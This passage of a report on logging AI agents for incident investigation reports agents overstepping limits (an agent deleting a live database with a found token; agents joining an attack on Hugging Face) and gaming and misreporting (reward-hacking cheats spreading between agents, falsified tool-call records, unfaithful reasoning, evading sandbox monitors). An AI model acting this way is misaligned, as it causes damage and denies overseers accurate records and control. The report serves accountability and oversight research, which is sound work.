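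Regulation 157 makes a working recorder a condition of automated driving. Before a high-risk AI system goes on sale, its provider must show that it meets the AI Act's requirements, including Article 12. However, the Act does not describe a test of the log itself, such as checking whether an outsider can reconstruct a staged incident from the records. The 2025 international draft has a clause on monitoring the logging component for anomalies. It also requires the provider to document how the system reacts to failures such as a full log memory, but it does not specify what the reaction must be, so a provider could apparently document that its agent keeps working without a log.

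## Which events should an agent's log record?

A short list of compulsory events would give investigators something to rely on, whatever else a company chose to log. The list for automated cars is a natural starting point, because most of its items have a counterpart for agents:

| In a car | For an agent | What the entry should contain |
|---|---|---|
| System on or off | A run starts or ends | The task, the person or agent that set it, and the tools, accounts and permissions granted |
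| Change of control | A person approves, refuses, changes or stops an action, or takes over the task | Who decided, what they saw and what they decided |
| Takeover request | The agent asks for help or confirmation | The question, and the answer if one came |
| Technical fault | A tool fails, or a rule blocks an action | The attempted action and the reason it failed |
| Software version | Versions of the model, instructions and tools | All versions at the start, and any later change |
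| Manoeuvre, such as a lane change | An action that changes something outside the agent | The exact command, the credentials used and the result |
| Position | The account, system or file acted upon | Its name, and whether it is live or a test copy |

Section 63a requires no entry for actions, because its record only has to show whether the human or the system was driving. An agent's log needs one, because knowing that the agent was active explains little about an incident. The closest precedent is UN Regulation 157, which requires entries for emergency manoeuvres and some lane changes.

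The entry for the start of a run also needs more detail than its equivalent in a car, because an agent's abilities depend on its tools and permissions. This information is rarely public. Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026) catalogued 487 publicly disclosed incidents and vulnerabilities in *The Agent Incident Registry*, but could not code the agent's tool access for any of them.

An agent's log should include blocked actions because they can change how later actions are interpreted. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical agent that tries to send an email, is blocked by a policy check, rewrites the text and sends it after a person approves the second version. If the log contains only the email that was sent, nobody can tell whether the agent did its job properly or got around a rule.

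Nian and colleagues also prove that if checking a rule requires a certain field and no relevant entry contains it, the log cannot show whether the agent broke the rule, however many events it holds. For example, a firm that forbids its agent to cancel bookings without approval could not check compliance using a log of a million tool calls with no field for approvals.

The version entry has to cover the agent's instructions as well as its model. Ezell and colleagues cite xAI's chatbot Grok, which in May 2025 began bringing up an alleged "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. xAI attributed this to a change in the system prompt, which would not have appeared in a record of the model's version.

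### People and agents share control

Several parties can share control of a single action by an agent. If an agent proposes a cancellation and carries it out once a clerk approves it, a log entry reading "human in control" or "agent in control" would be misleading.

Pustozerova and colleagues therefore describe autonomy as a spectrum, from agents whose code goes live only after a person presses "approve" to agents that run their code continuously without the user checking it. They would record both the autonomy that the design allows and the autonomy in effect during the incident, since the two can differ. For example, a firm might buy an agent that asks for approval before every payment and then turn that feature off.

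One way to record shared control is to split each action into its stages. Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Agent Flight Recorder*, propose eight fields for every action:

- the action that the model proposed;
- the automatic rules that checked it, and their verdicts;
- any human approval, including the text the person saw;
- the command that actually ran;
- its effects;
- the information the agent had drawn on, and whether it was working in a test or live environment;
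- the versions of the agent's code and tools;
- the agent that delegated the task, if there was one.

Separate fields also make a log easier to search. In one of the researchers' tests, a text search of an ordinary log for safety checks returned 79 matches, only one of them relevant. A search of the structured log returned only the relevant entry. The incident was artificial and the researchers wrote the searches themselves, so the advantage may be smaller in practice.

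An agent's log also has to identify more parties than a car's. Besides the user and the deployer, Chan and colleagues count tool providers and developers, and the model and the scaffolding may have different developers. Because agents can start other agents, the entry for each run should identify the person or agent that started it, so that an investigator can follow the chain back to a person.

Requests for help also differ between cars and agents. A car that asks its driver to take over is still moving, so the driver's response time is critical. An agent can usually wait for an answer, so whether it asked at all matters more. A log with no request is ambiguous, because the agent may not have asked or the recorder may have missed the request. Nian and colleagues suggest explicit markers for the beginning and end of each phase of a run, which would make some of these gaps visible, though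 they consider the problem unsolved.

Finally, an agent may cause harm without any single event comparable to a crash. Chan and colleagues give the example of an agent that continually recruits staff for a company, from screening CVs to evaluating the people it has hired. If its choices were biased, the pattern might become visible only after many decisions, and no individual decision would trigger a recorder. Harm can also begin long before anyone notices it, as when an attacker plants false information in an agent's memory. Pustozerova and colleagues leave open how much activity before and after an incident a log needs to cover. A minimal log should therefore add entries throughout a run, like a driving-mode recorder, rather than only when triggered, like an EDR.

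### A database deleted in nine seconds

In July 2025 a coding agent from Replit deleted a live database during a code freeze, when nobody should have been changing anything. The account in Fortune (2025) draws on social media posts by the user, Jason Lemkin. A similar case from 2026 is better documented, because the customer and the company hosting the data both published accounts that quote the command the agent ran.

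The AI Incident Database's *Railway API* dates this case to 24 April 2026. The customer was PocketOS, a small company that makes booking software for car rental firms. Its agent was the programming tool Cursor, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, reports that the agent was working on a routine task in the staging environment, a copy of the system for testing, when it encountered credentials that did not match. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, PocketOS's cloud provider, using an access token it had found in an unrelated file.

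The volume held the live database, and deleting it took nine seconds. The next morning, customers arrived to collect cars from rental firms that had no record of their bookings. PocketOS restored a three-month-old backup. Railway later recovered the data, according to *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, by the company's Mahmoud Abdelwahab.

Neither account includes the agent's log. Judging by what they report, a minimal log might have contained these entries:

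- **Run starts:** routine task in the staging environment; Cursor with Claude Opus 4.6; the version of PocketOS's project rules; the tools and permissions granted.
- **Fault:** credentials do not match.
- **Action:** delete a volume at Railway, with the volume's identifier and a reference to the token.
- **Result:** volume deleted.

If the agent acted entirely on its own initiative, as Crane writes, there would be no request for confirmation and no approval between the fault and the action. Neither account makes clear whether Cursor's settings required approval for such a command. A minimal log that reliably recorded requests and approvals would show whether anyone approved the command.

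This case shows how a minimal log could fail. The agent sent the deletion with curl, a general-purpose program for sending web requests. If the recorder had stored only the tool's name, the entry might have read "terminal command", like the entries for many harmless steps. Pustozerova and colleagues describe a similar problem with agents that use a browser, where a log may show that the agent clicked on part of a page but not that it clicked "approve". The recorder therefore needs to store the full command or use software that can recognise what the command does.

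The other difficulty is recording the equivalent of the car's position, which is the environment the agent acted on. The command identified the volume only by a string of characters, which did not show whether the data were live. The recorder would have had to get that information from Railway. If it had copied the environment from the agent's task, it would have recorded "staging" and repeated the agent's mistake.

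A full activity log would answer more questions:

| Question | Minimal log | Full activity log |
|---|---|---|
| Which command deleted the data, and when? | Yes | Yes |
| Which token did the agent use? | Yes | Yes |
| Did it ask first, and did anyone approve? | Yes | Yes |
| Where did it find the token? | No | Yes, because the log contains the files it opened |
| Had it seen any sign that the volume was live? | No | Yes |
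| What exactly did its instructions forbid? | Only if someone kept that version of the text | Yes |
| Why did it choose to delete the volume? | No | Perhaps, if it recorded its reasoning |
| Why did the token allow the deletion? | No | No |
| Did the backups survive? | No | No |

The exact wording of the agent's instructions matters. After the deletion, Crane asked the agent for an explanation, and it wrote that it had violated every principle it was given. But the rule it quoted prohibited "destructive/irreversible git commands" unless the user explicitly requested them. The agent deleted the volume without using Git, a program for managing versions of code, so the rule did not literally cover the deletion, although its purpose clearly did. An investigator would need the complete rules to decide whether the agent had disobeyed an instruction or PocketOS had left a gap in the rules.

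What Crane calls the agent's confession is an explanation the model produced after the event, in response to a question, not a record of how the agent reached its decision. A full log would at least let people check parts of the explanation. For example, the agent wrote that it had not read Railway's documentation, and the log would show whether it had opened those pages.

The companies disagree on the last two questions in the table. Crane writes that the token was meant only for managing web domains, and that Railway offered no way to limit what a token could do. Abdelwahab replies that narrower tokens existed, but admits that the process did not make the right choice obvious. Crane also believed that the deletion had destroyed the backups, but Abdelwahab says it only made them look unavailable. To settle these points, an investigator would need Railway's documentation and records as they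 stood on the day.

Abdelwahab adds that users had 48 hours to undo deletions made through Railway's website, but the route the agent used deleted data immediately. This difference was one reason a single mistaken command did so much damage, and readers could not have learned of it from the agent's log either. Railway has since introduced the same delay for both.

### Two lists of what investigators need

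Ezell and colleagues include this kind of information about tools in their proposal. They start from the possible causes of an incident and work out what an investigator would need to identify each one. They divide the causes into three groups.

System factors are built into the agent through its training data, training methods, system prompt or scaffolding. Contextual factors come from the situation, such as an unclear task, a tool with excessive permissions or a web page with hidden instructions. Cognitive errors are visible mistakes in how the agent handles its inputs. It may overlook or misunderstand something, make a poor choice, or carry out a good one badly. The researchers stress that this term does not imply that agents think like people.

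The PocketOS case may involve all three groups of factors. Cursor's safeguards did not stop the command, the token allowed more than the task required, and the agent apparently assumed that the deletion would affect only test data. Each possible cause calls for different evidence. According to Ezell and colleagues, user prompts, web pages and details about tools help to identify contextual factors, while the system prompt, the scaffolding's logs and the development documents help to identify system factors. The model's reasoning, its outputs and actions, and data such as timestamps can help to identify factors in all three groups.

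They also separate what belongs in an incident report from what companies should keep in case investigators ask for it. A report would include:

- a redacted log, or its non-sensitive parts;
- the exact version of the model and system, and links to public documentation;
- settings needed to reconstruct the incident, if they are not sensitive;
- basic facts about each tool, such as its version and the actions it makes possible.

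Companies would keep the complete log, documents on how they trained and tested the model, and a list of changes for each new version. For every tool, they would keep the agent's attempted actions, the information it received, any errors, the instructions for using the tool, and how the agent gained access. They would also record the tool's state, such as the contents of a shopping cart, before, during and after its use. To re-run a serious incident, investigators might also need access to the same version of the model.

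Pustozerova and colleagues wrote their list of 17 items for security incidents, in which someone attacks an agent. This explains most of the differences. An investigator looking for an attacker has to find out where a malicious instruction entered, whose permissions it exploited and how far it spread.

| Information | Ezell and colleagues | Pustozerova and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | System prompts and user prompts | All messages between agent and user |
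| Reasoning | Reasoning traces | All text produced during reasoning |
| Outside information | Web pages and other external inputs | Data with their origin or version |
| Memory | Stored data that tools use for personalisation | All data read and all changes written |
| Tools | Attempted actions, results, errors and the tool's state | Tools available and tools used, with inputs and responses; effects on the operating system |
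| Access | How the agent gained access | The agent's identity, its authentication tokens and the limits of trust between components |
| Autonomy | No separate item | Autonomy allowed and autonomy exercised |
| Delegation | No separate item | The full chain from the person or agent that began the task |
| Several models or agents | Logs of every model in the system | Planned and actual structure, coordination rules and all messages between agents |
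| Development | Training documents, system files and change logs | No separate item |
| Re-running the incident | Model version, settings and access to the model | No separate item |

Both lists would have helped with the PocketOS incident. Pustozerova and colleagues' list covers available tools, identity and autonomy, so it would have shown that the agent could do more than its task required. Ezell and colleagues' list would have included Railway's documentation and any recent change to Cursor or the model.

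If a log contained working authentication tokens, anyone who could read it, including another agent, could use them. The PocketOS deletion began with a token stored in a file. A safer log would store a reference that identifies each token but can't be used to authenticate.

Ezell and colleagues adapted methods from fields such as aviation, while Pustozerova and colleagues drew on expert opinion and call their scheme preliminary. Neither list is based on a test of how well investigators solve incidents with and without each item. However, experimental evidence supports recording an agent's inputs as well as its outputs. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026) tested methods for identifying which agent and which step caused a group of agents to fail. The methods were up to 76 per cent more accurate with full records than with records of the outputs alone.

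Analysis remains difficult even with more data. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) compares several automated methods and finds that all of them are markedly worse at identifying the decisive step than at identifying the responsible agent. Knowing whose agent failed may be enough in a dispute between two companies, but a developer usually needs to know the step to prevent a repeat.

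### Does a log need messages from other agents?

Experiments with about 20,000 agents in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) suggest that investigators need complete records of what agents tell each other, even though these records could be very large. The experiments also suggest that messages alone are not enough.

Each agent received a programming problem with a faulty test that no correct solution could pass. The instructions forbade tricks such as writing code that just returned the answer needed to pass the test. An honest agent could submit correct code that failed the test, or report the fault. Among agents working alone, 7 per cent cheated.

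In other experiments, agents worked in teams and could open a shared file containing their teammates' earlier code. Each submission was labelled "accepted" if it had passed the tests and "rejected" if it had not. Of the agents that saw a cheat labelled "accepted", 94 per cent cheated, compared with 4 per cent of those that saw only honest work.

If each agent's log covered only its own actions, an investigator would find several agents that had broken the same rule but nothing connecting them. Comparing their code might not reveal a connection either, since every agent that cheated in Vaid's first experiment wrote its own version of the cheat. The connection would appear only in a record of what each agent had read. A log of direct messages would not show it, because the cheat spread through a file.

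The log also has to preserve the file as the agent saw it. When Vaid added one line stating that an audit had reversed the acceptance, the share of agents that copied the cheat fell from 96 to 68 per cent. If somebody corrected the label after the incident, an investigator who opened the current file would underestimate how strongly the original version had encouraged the agents to copy the cheat. A system could store each version once and let the agents' logs refer to it.

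The log should also record direct messages between agents. In one experiment with a team chat, 54 of 84 agents cheated when nobody commented on the cheat, 53 did when the cheater recommended it, and 18 did when an honest agent posted a warning. A log without the chat would not show whether an agent had cheated despite a warning.

An agent's log should record its exact instructions, because a single sentence in them can lead agents to cheat without seeing another agent do so. When the instructions said that code would be accepted if it passed the visible tests, 30 of 68 agents cheated this way, compared with 4 of 68 in teams whose instructions lacked that sentence and whose shared file was empty. The log should also identify the model, which matters too. None of the 84 agents running Claude Opus 5.5 cheated after seeing an accepted cheat, and all of them reported the faulty test.

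The cause may also lie in an earlier task. Vaid gave agents a second problem in the same conversation, with an empty shared file. Of those that had seen an accepted cheat during the first problem, 70 per cent cheated again, compared with 32 per cent of those that had started with an empty file. A log that began with the second problem would leave out the most likely explanation for the cheating.

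Even a complete log would show that an agent had seen a cheat but not whether it cheated for that reason. In one experiment, the first accepted cheat in the file raised the cheating rate from 44 to 96 per cent. Up to 44 of every 96 agents that cheated after seeing it might have done so anyway, and their logs could look the same as the others'. The experiments used deliberately flawed programming tasks, and in most experiments Vaid planted the first cheat. How often such behaviour spreads among agents in ordinary use is unknown.

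For agents that work together, the minimal list therefore also needs a reference to every message the agent receives and every shared file it opens, with the sender or author and the version. To trace cheating from one agent to the next, an investigator also needs the same identifiers in all the logs. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) makes whoever operates the orchestration layer (the software that coordinates the agents) responsible for keeping such records consistent.

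## Can a log show why a learned system acted as it did?

An investigator may want to know what a system did, what information it had, and why that information led to that action. The Leipzig log shows that the agent cancelled booking 4471 and that it had already received the refund terms. It does not show why the agent then chose the non-refundable booking.

Vehicle recorders don't explain driving decisions either. The EDR and the driving-mode recorder cover only what happened, and the images that UN Regulation 185 requires show what was in view of the car's cameras. After the Tempe crash, investigators could explain the system's changing predictions because Uber's engineers had written the rule that discarded an object's earlier positions. If a single learned model turns camera images directly into steering and braking, there may be no such rule to find and no classification to log.

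It is hard to prevent the next crash without knowing what caused the last one. Ezell and colleagues give the example of two accidents that involved the same self-driving vehicle and similar harm. One followed unexpected braking, and in the other the system misidentified a stop sign. A database that listed both simply as collisions with injuries would not show that the two failures need different repairs.

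### Does written reasoning give the real reason?

A model's written reasoning, often called its chain of thought, is the closest thing to an explanation in an agent's log. Researchers call it faithful if it reflects what produced the answer. Developers train models to reach good answers, but this training doesn't guarantee that the reasoning is faithful.

Researchers can test faithfulness without looking inside the model. They ask a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint that points to an option the model didn't choose, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours A. If the model switches to A, the hint probably caused the switch. They then check whether the written reasoning mentions the hint.

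In April 2025 Anthropic published results on how often two models, its own Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek's R1, mentioned in their reasoning a hint that had influenced their answer. Claude did so 25 per cent of the time and R1 39 per cent. For more troubling hints, such as a message that the model had gained unauthorised access to the answer, the figures were 41 per cent for Claude and 19 per cent for R1. Reasoning that left out the hint was on average much longer than reasoning that mentioned it, so brevity does not explain the omissions.

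Anthropic also trained models in an environment that rewarded them for choosing wrong answers that matched a hint. The models learned to choose these answers in more than 99 per cent of cases, but in most of the test scenarios they mentioned the hint less than 2 per cent of the time. Instead, they often wrote a false argument for the wrong answer. This is a serious problem for an investigator, because a log can contain a plausible reason that had nothing to do with the decision. In the Leipzig case, the agent might write that the lower booking number must be the duplicate, when it had picked whichever booking came first in the list.

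These were quiz questions that the models could answer without writing anything down. Anthropic acknowledged that on harder tasks a model might have to write out its true reasoning. It trained Claude on difficult mathematics and programming problems to encourage this. Faithfulness improved at first but levelled off at 28 per cent on one test and 20 per cent on another.

Studies from 2026 give more mixed results. *Lie to Me* (2026) reports that three models mentioned hints in 93 to 98 per cent of their reasoning traces but in only 0 to 5 per cent of their final answers. These figures are rough because they come from keyword searches, but the gap is so large that an agent's final answer is clearly no substitute for its reasoning. The share of reasoning rated as faithful also depended heavily on the scoring method, at 69.7 per cent with one automated judge and 82.6 per cent with another method.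 Both are far above Anthropic's 2025 figures, but the models and scoring differed, so this does not prove that reasoning has become more faithful.

Newer models can also solve harder problems without writing anything down. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tested models on mathematics problems without letting them write out their working. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, compared with about six minutes for earlier models, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the tests. Recent models were also better at leaving particular content out of their written reasoning when researchers told them to, though they struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. AISI did not measure how often models leave content out in ordinary use.

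OpenAI's findings became less reassuring during the year. In March, *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* treated this lack of control as good news because a model that cannot choose what it writes has difficulty hiding anything. By November, *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) had found that further training can increase this control, and that better base models reason better without writing out their reasoning. OpenAI calls its measures of these abilities imperfect, but expects more intelligent models to be harder to monitor through their reasoning.

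### What the reasoning is still good for

Written reasoning remains useful because today's models need it for long tasks. A model passes each piece of text through a fixed number of processing layers, so it can do only a limited amount of work before it produces the next word. If a plan takes more steps than the layers can handle, the model has to write the intermediate results into the text. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) argues that the most severe risks mostly involve hard tasks of this kind. The AISI results suggest that models can do increasingly long tasks without writing out their reasoning, so a plan that needed written working in 2025 may not need it now.

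In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of agents that were supposed to work in isolation. About 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) draws on about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' unedited reasoning, and on the messages they sent each other. The reasoning and messages suggest that the agents mainly wanted to find out how the automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it. An investigator who knew only about the break-in might have concluded that they wanted to steal the answers to their test.

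The reasoning also helped to expose false entries in the record of actions. Some agents had found a way to run one command while the transcript showed another. METR found such falsified tool calls in about 7 per cent of the transcripts, all apparently small tests. In one, the recorded command should have printed "REAL", but the result was "SPOOFTEST", and the agent then noted in its reasoning that the trick had worked. The agents showed little interest in falsifying the reasoning itself.

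METR could not read this much text unaided, so it relied heavily on AI agents to analyse the transcripts. Some of these agents made mistakes that the researchers did not notice for some time. METR also could not rule out that these agents had misled it, since they ran on one of the models involved in the attack.

Written reasoning is therefore much stronger evidence against an agent than for it. If the reasoning sets out a plan to cheat and the agent then carries it out, the two records support each other. Ezell and colleagues cite an OpenAI agent whose reasoning contained a plan to skip the tests of its code. The absence of such a plan proves little, and it proves even less if the developer penalised the model during training for writing about cheating, because this can teach a model to keep cheating without mentioning it. An investigator would need to ask the developer whether it did this.

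Records of actions alone are not a safe alternative. *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, 2026), a report for AISI based partly on interviews with 25 experts, calls written reasoning the most informative signal available and monitoring of actions alone a floor. In a later AISI test, models tried to break out of a simulated sandbox, an environment that restricts what they can reach, while a monitor checked only their actions. 凤凰网科技 reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped without setting off an alarm in 45 per cent of its attempts in the least protected sandbox, compared with less than 15 per cent for earlier models. The 45 per cent figure excludes the 64 per cent of runs in which the model refused to try, and it comes from a version without its usual safeguards. An investigator who already knows that something went wrong has an easier job than a monitor that must raise the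 alarm in time, but can still overlook the same harmless-looking steps.

Many deployers cannot log a model's full reasoning because companies such as OpenAI and Google give customers of their commercial models only a summary of it. The summary may leave out an important sentence, and the deployer cannot check. Even METR, which read the original text at OpenAI's offices, could publish only thirty verbatim excerpts because OpenAI wanted to protect its intellectual property.

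### Running the decision again

Another way to examine a decision is replay: an expert restores the recorded situation and runs the system again. In the Leipzig case, this would mean returning to 09:14:06, when the agent had the search results but had not yet chosen a booking. The expert would need:

- the exact versions of the model and the scaffolding;
- the full input, including the system prompt and all earlier text in the task;
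- settings such as the temperature, which controls how much chance affects the choice of words;
- the random seed, a number that fixes the sequence of chance choices;
- the recorded tool results, because the live booking site no longer lists booking 4471 as active;
- the contents of the agent's memory at that moment;
- details of the hardware and software that ran the model.

A model assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word, and the software then picks one. At a temperature of zero, the software always picks the most probable token, which should make the output identical each time the same input is run, but in practice the output often varies.

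In September 2025, the company Thinking Machines Lab measured this for *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* by sending the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to the same open model 1,000 times at a temperature of zero. The model gave 80 different answers, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 of them gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

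The differences begin with rounding. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order of a calculation can change the result. Adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, because the 0.1 is lost in rounding, but subtracting 10²⁰ from itself first and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1. Servers process requests from many customers in batches, and the size of the batch can change the order in which the software adds numbers. The output can therefore depend on how busy the server was. The effect is usually tiny, but it can change which token the model chooses when two are almost equally probable. The model then builds on that token, and the texts diverge.

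Thinking Machines Lab rewrote the calculations so that the order of addition no longer depended on the batch size, and all 1,000 answers came out the same. The fix made the software slower. In a separate test with a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 26 seconds with the standard software, 55 seconds with the first version of the fix and 42 seconds with an improved version. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how SGLang, a widely used open-source program for running models, adopted the approach.

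The fix works only if the hardware and software stay the same. A 2025 conference paper, *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, found that changing the number or version of the graphics processors can change the output significantly. Models that write out their reasoning are especially sensitive, because a rounding difference in an early token can lead to a different line of reasoning. In an agent, it could also lead to a different tool call, and the rest of the recorded run would then no longer match the new run.

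An exact replay of the recorded model and inputs can help check whether someone altered the log afterwards. If the replay reliably produces the recorded cancellation, tampering is less likely. If it does not, the cause may be tampering, but on an ordinary server it may equally be differences in rounding. Neither result explains why the agent chose booking 4471.

### Changing one input

To look for a cause, the expert can change one recorded input and rerun the decision many times, with a different random seed each time. This applies the method of the hint experiments to a real incident.

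In the Leipzig log, booking 4471 came first in the search results. To test whether the order mattered, the expert might run the decision 200 times with the original list and 200 times with the two bookings swapped. The results might be:

| Search results | Runs | Runs that cancelled no. 4471 |
|---|---|---|
| No. 4471 first, as recorded | 200 | 120 (60%) |
| No. 4498 first | 200 | 30 (15%) |

The order made a difference of 45 percentage points, with a margin of error of about eight points. Of every 60 wrong cancellations with the original list, about 15 would probably have happened anyway, so the order was decisive in roughly three-quarters of the 60. The expert could say only that the order was probably decisive in the real cancellation.

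The number of runs matters because, with only one run of each version, the chance of seeing a wrong cancellation with the original list and none with the swapped list would be 0.6 × 0.85, or about 50 per cent. A company that re-ran the task once, saw the right booking cancelled and declared the agent sound would have almost no evidence for that claim.

The same method can show whether a precaution would have worked. Suppose the expert adds a sentence to the system prompt telling the agent to compare refund terms, and the wrong cancellations fall to 2 in 200. The developer could then have prevented nearly all of these mistakes by including that sentence. This resembles the calculation for the lorry crash, where an expert works out whether the driver could have stopped in time. More than one change may prevent the mistakes, so finding one cause does not rule out others.

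If the agent makes a different tool call when re-run with the change, the log contains no result for that call, so somebody has to simulate the booking site. The model may also behave differently if something in the simulation reveals that it is a test. Taylor and colleagues report that this behaviour already threatens the validity of some safety audits.

The greatest obstacle is often lack of access to the model. When METR investigated the Hugging Face attack, it could not run the unreleased model behind about 95 per cent of the agents. OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted the model after the incident, and that its own researchers could not use it either. METR could read what the agents had written but could not test what would have changed their behaviour. A successor model is a poor substitute because it may respond quite differently to the same input. A firm that runs an open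 model on its own servers can keep a copy, but one that rents access depends on the provider to preserve the old version and make it available.

### Looking inside the model

Interpretability researchers directly study the calculations inside a model. An ordinary log does not contain these calculations, but an expert who has the model and the recorded text can largely reproduce them. Chance affects the result much less than in a replay, because the expert runs the recorded words through the model instead of generating new ones.

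The simplest tool is a probe, a small program that learns to recognise a particular property from the model's internal activity. *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026) describes a study by Mirtaheri and Belkin that used probes to predict whether a model would use a planted hint. Before the model had written any reasoning, the probes were as accurate as an AI monitor that read the full reasoning, so signs of the hint's influence were already present inside the model. After the model had finished, the probes were more accurate than the monitor.

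A probe could help in the Leipzig case if somebody had trained it on similar decisions that depended on the order of a list. But it can detect only the property it was trained to find, so the investigator must first suspect that property. It also shows only that a pattern accompanies a decision, which is weaker evidence than showing that changing the pattern changes the decision.

More ambitious methods try to put a model's calculations into words. *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) translates the model's internal activity at each layer into text and tracks how ideas emerge and reach the output. A second program uses these traces to detect unfaithful reasoning and locate where it begins. The method worked on several datasets and types of model, and the paper describes it as a step towards understanding how reasoning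 fails. A court would still need to know how often such a translation is wrong.

As of May 2026, Taylor and colleagues considered methods for examining a model's internals a promising backstop, but not mature enough to make up for losses elsewhere. Developers had begun to use simple probes in some products, but the more advanced techniques were still experimental. These methods also require much deeper access than a log provides. Ezell and colleagues suggest that developers let investigators work on site or through a specially secured connection, at least after severe incidents.

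Even a complete account of one decision would not explain how the model came to work that way, because that depends on its training, which an activity log does not record. In April 2025 an update made OpenAI's GPT-4o excessively flattering. Ezell and colleagues note that the cause was not obvious even to OpenAI, which concluded that several changes might have combined to cause the problem, though each had looked beneficial. METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack did not cover how the behaviour arose in training. According to The Decoder, METR wants independent researchers to trace such behaviour to particular training runs, and acknowledges that a full investigation could take weeks or months.

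### Does a court need to know why?

A log may seem of little use for holding anyone responsible if nobody can establish why an agent acted. Winter (2026) argues in *Suspicious Minds* that AI systems people cannot monitor undermine accountability, and that scrutiny must not be sacrificed for progress in capabilities.

Courts often decide who is liable without knowing the inner cause of an act. A German court can hold a car's keeper liable even if nobody was at fault, and it can judge how quickly a driver responded to a takeover request without knowing what the driver was thinking. In the Leipzig case, the log shows that the clerk did not specify a booking and that the firm let the agent cancel without approval. In the PocketOS case, the dispute over whether the access token allowed too much does not depend on the model's reasoning.

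The inner cause matters more in a claim against the developer, but behaviour can often be evidence there too. If an agent cancels the wrong booking in 60 per cent of repeated runs, a customer has a good argument that the product is defective, even if no one can explain the mechanism. If a hiring agent rejects an applicant, an expert can rerun the decision several hundred times with only the name on the application changed. A clear difference in the rejection rate would be strong evidence of discrimination, whatever reasons the agent wrote down.

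The objection that learned systems are opaque is weaker than it first appears when the question is who is liable, provided the log is complete and somebody can still run the model. It is much stronger when the aim is to prevent further mistakes. The Leipzig developer could stop this mistake by sorting the search results differently, but would not know whether the model also favours the first item when it chooses suppliers or job applicants.

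Pustozerova and colleagues point out that nobody has yet defined precisely what incident reports are for. Such reports could help people reproduce an incident, or provide evidence that meets a court's standards. A reliable record of the instruction, permissions, approvals and command may be enough for a court. An engineer who wants to reproduce the decision also needs the model, its settings and everything it had read.

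## How much should be stored, and for how long?

Keeping everything an agent has read should cost little, because text takes up little space. Agents' logs become large mainly when software saves the same text repeatedly.

### An agent's log beside a car's

A driving-mode recorder might collect 2,500 entries in six months, which take up about 50 kilobytes. Suppose that an AI agent needs 200 steps for a task and that each step adds 2,000 tokens of instructions, model output and tool results. At about four bytes per token of English text, the log for that one task comes to 400,000 tokens, or 1.6 megabytes, about 32 times as much as the recorder stores in six months.

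An hour of raw camera data from a test vehicle can be more than three million times the size of the same agent log. Eight cameras that each take 30 images a second, with two million pixels per image and three bytes per pixel, produce 1.44 gigabytes a second, or 5.2 terabytes an hour. Even if compression shrank the images to a hundredth of their original size, an hour of driving would take up as much space as the logs of 32,000 such tasks.

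### Saving the same text 200 times

A language model retains nothing between calls, so the scaffolding normally resends the whole history at every step, as *CoACT* (2026) describes for coding agents. The resent material includes source code, search results, command outputs and test logs (*TraceLite*, 2026). In a 200-step run, a recorder that saves every input in full will save the text from the first step 200 times.

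If each step adds k tokens, the input is k tokens long at the first step, 2k at the second and nk at step n. The recorder saves the sum of these:

k + 2k + 3k + … + nk = kn(n + 1)/2

If an agent takes 200 steps and each adds 2,000 tokens, a recorder that saves the full context at every step stores 40.2 million tokens, or 161 megabytes. A recorder that saves only what each step added stores 400,000 tokens. Both logs contain the same information, but the first is about 100 times as large. Doubling the number of steps doubles the smaller log and roughly quadruples the larger one.

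Yu, Gui and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Footprint*, measured this in eight frameworks for building agents. In one test, an agent read the same two-kilobyte status file 200 times. LangGraph left 323 megabytes on the disk and AutoGen left 102 megabytes. Frameworks that limited the history they saved left between 1.4 and 36.4 megabytes. In the framework with the steepest growth, doubling the number of rounds almost quadrupled the storage, close to what the formula predicts.

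A larger log is not necessarily better. In another test, agents answered questions about a set of documents. LangGraph kept 5.1 megabytes per task and OpenAI's framework kept 0.33, yet Yu and colleagues could reconstruct the conversation history exactly from either. CrewAI kept about as much as OpenAI's framework, but its log lacked the structure needed to work out what the model had received in each call. SmolAgents kept nothing. Of the six frameworks with a complete history, only two had also saved the system prompt.

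Storing each piece of text once and referring to it by a short fingerprint calculated from its content makes the saved data smaller. When Yu and colleagues converted the data to this form, its size fell to between a fifth and a thirty-third of the original, and all 310 files passed the checks after being restored.

The formula assumes that the history only grows, but according to *Beyond Token Savings* (2026), modern coding agents remove, rewrite or summarise parts of it. If an agent never sends more than its latest 100,000 tokens, the full inputs in the example add up to 17.6 million tokens, still 44 times the additions alone. But if a summary had dropped the refund terms before the Leipzig agent chose a booking, a log of additions would wrongly suggest that the model still had them. Each time text is summarised or removed, the log therefore needs an entry identifying that text. *Beyond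 Token Savings* found that how and when the history is compressed can change which tasks an agent solves, so an investigator needs to take both into account.

### Teams, screenshots and files

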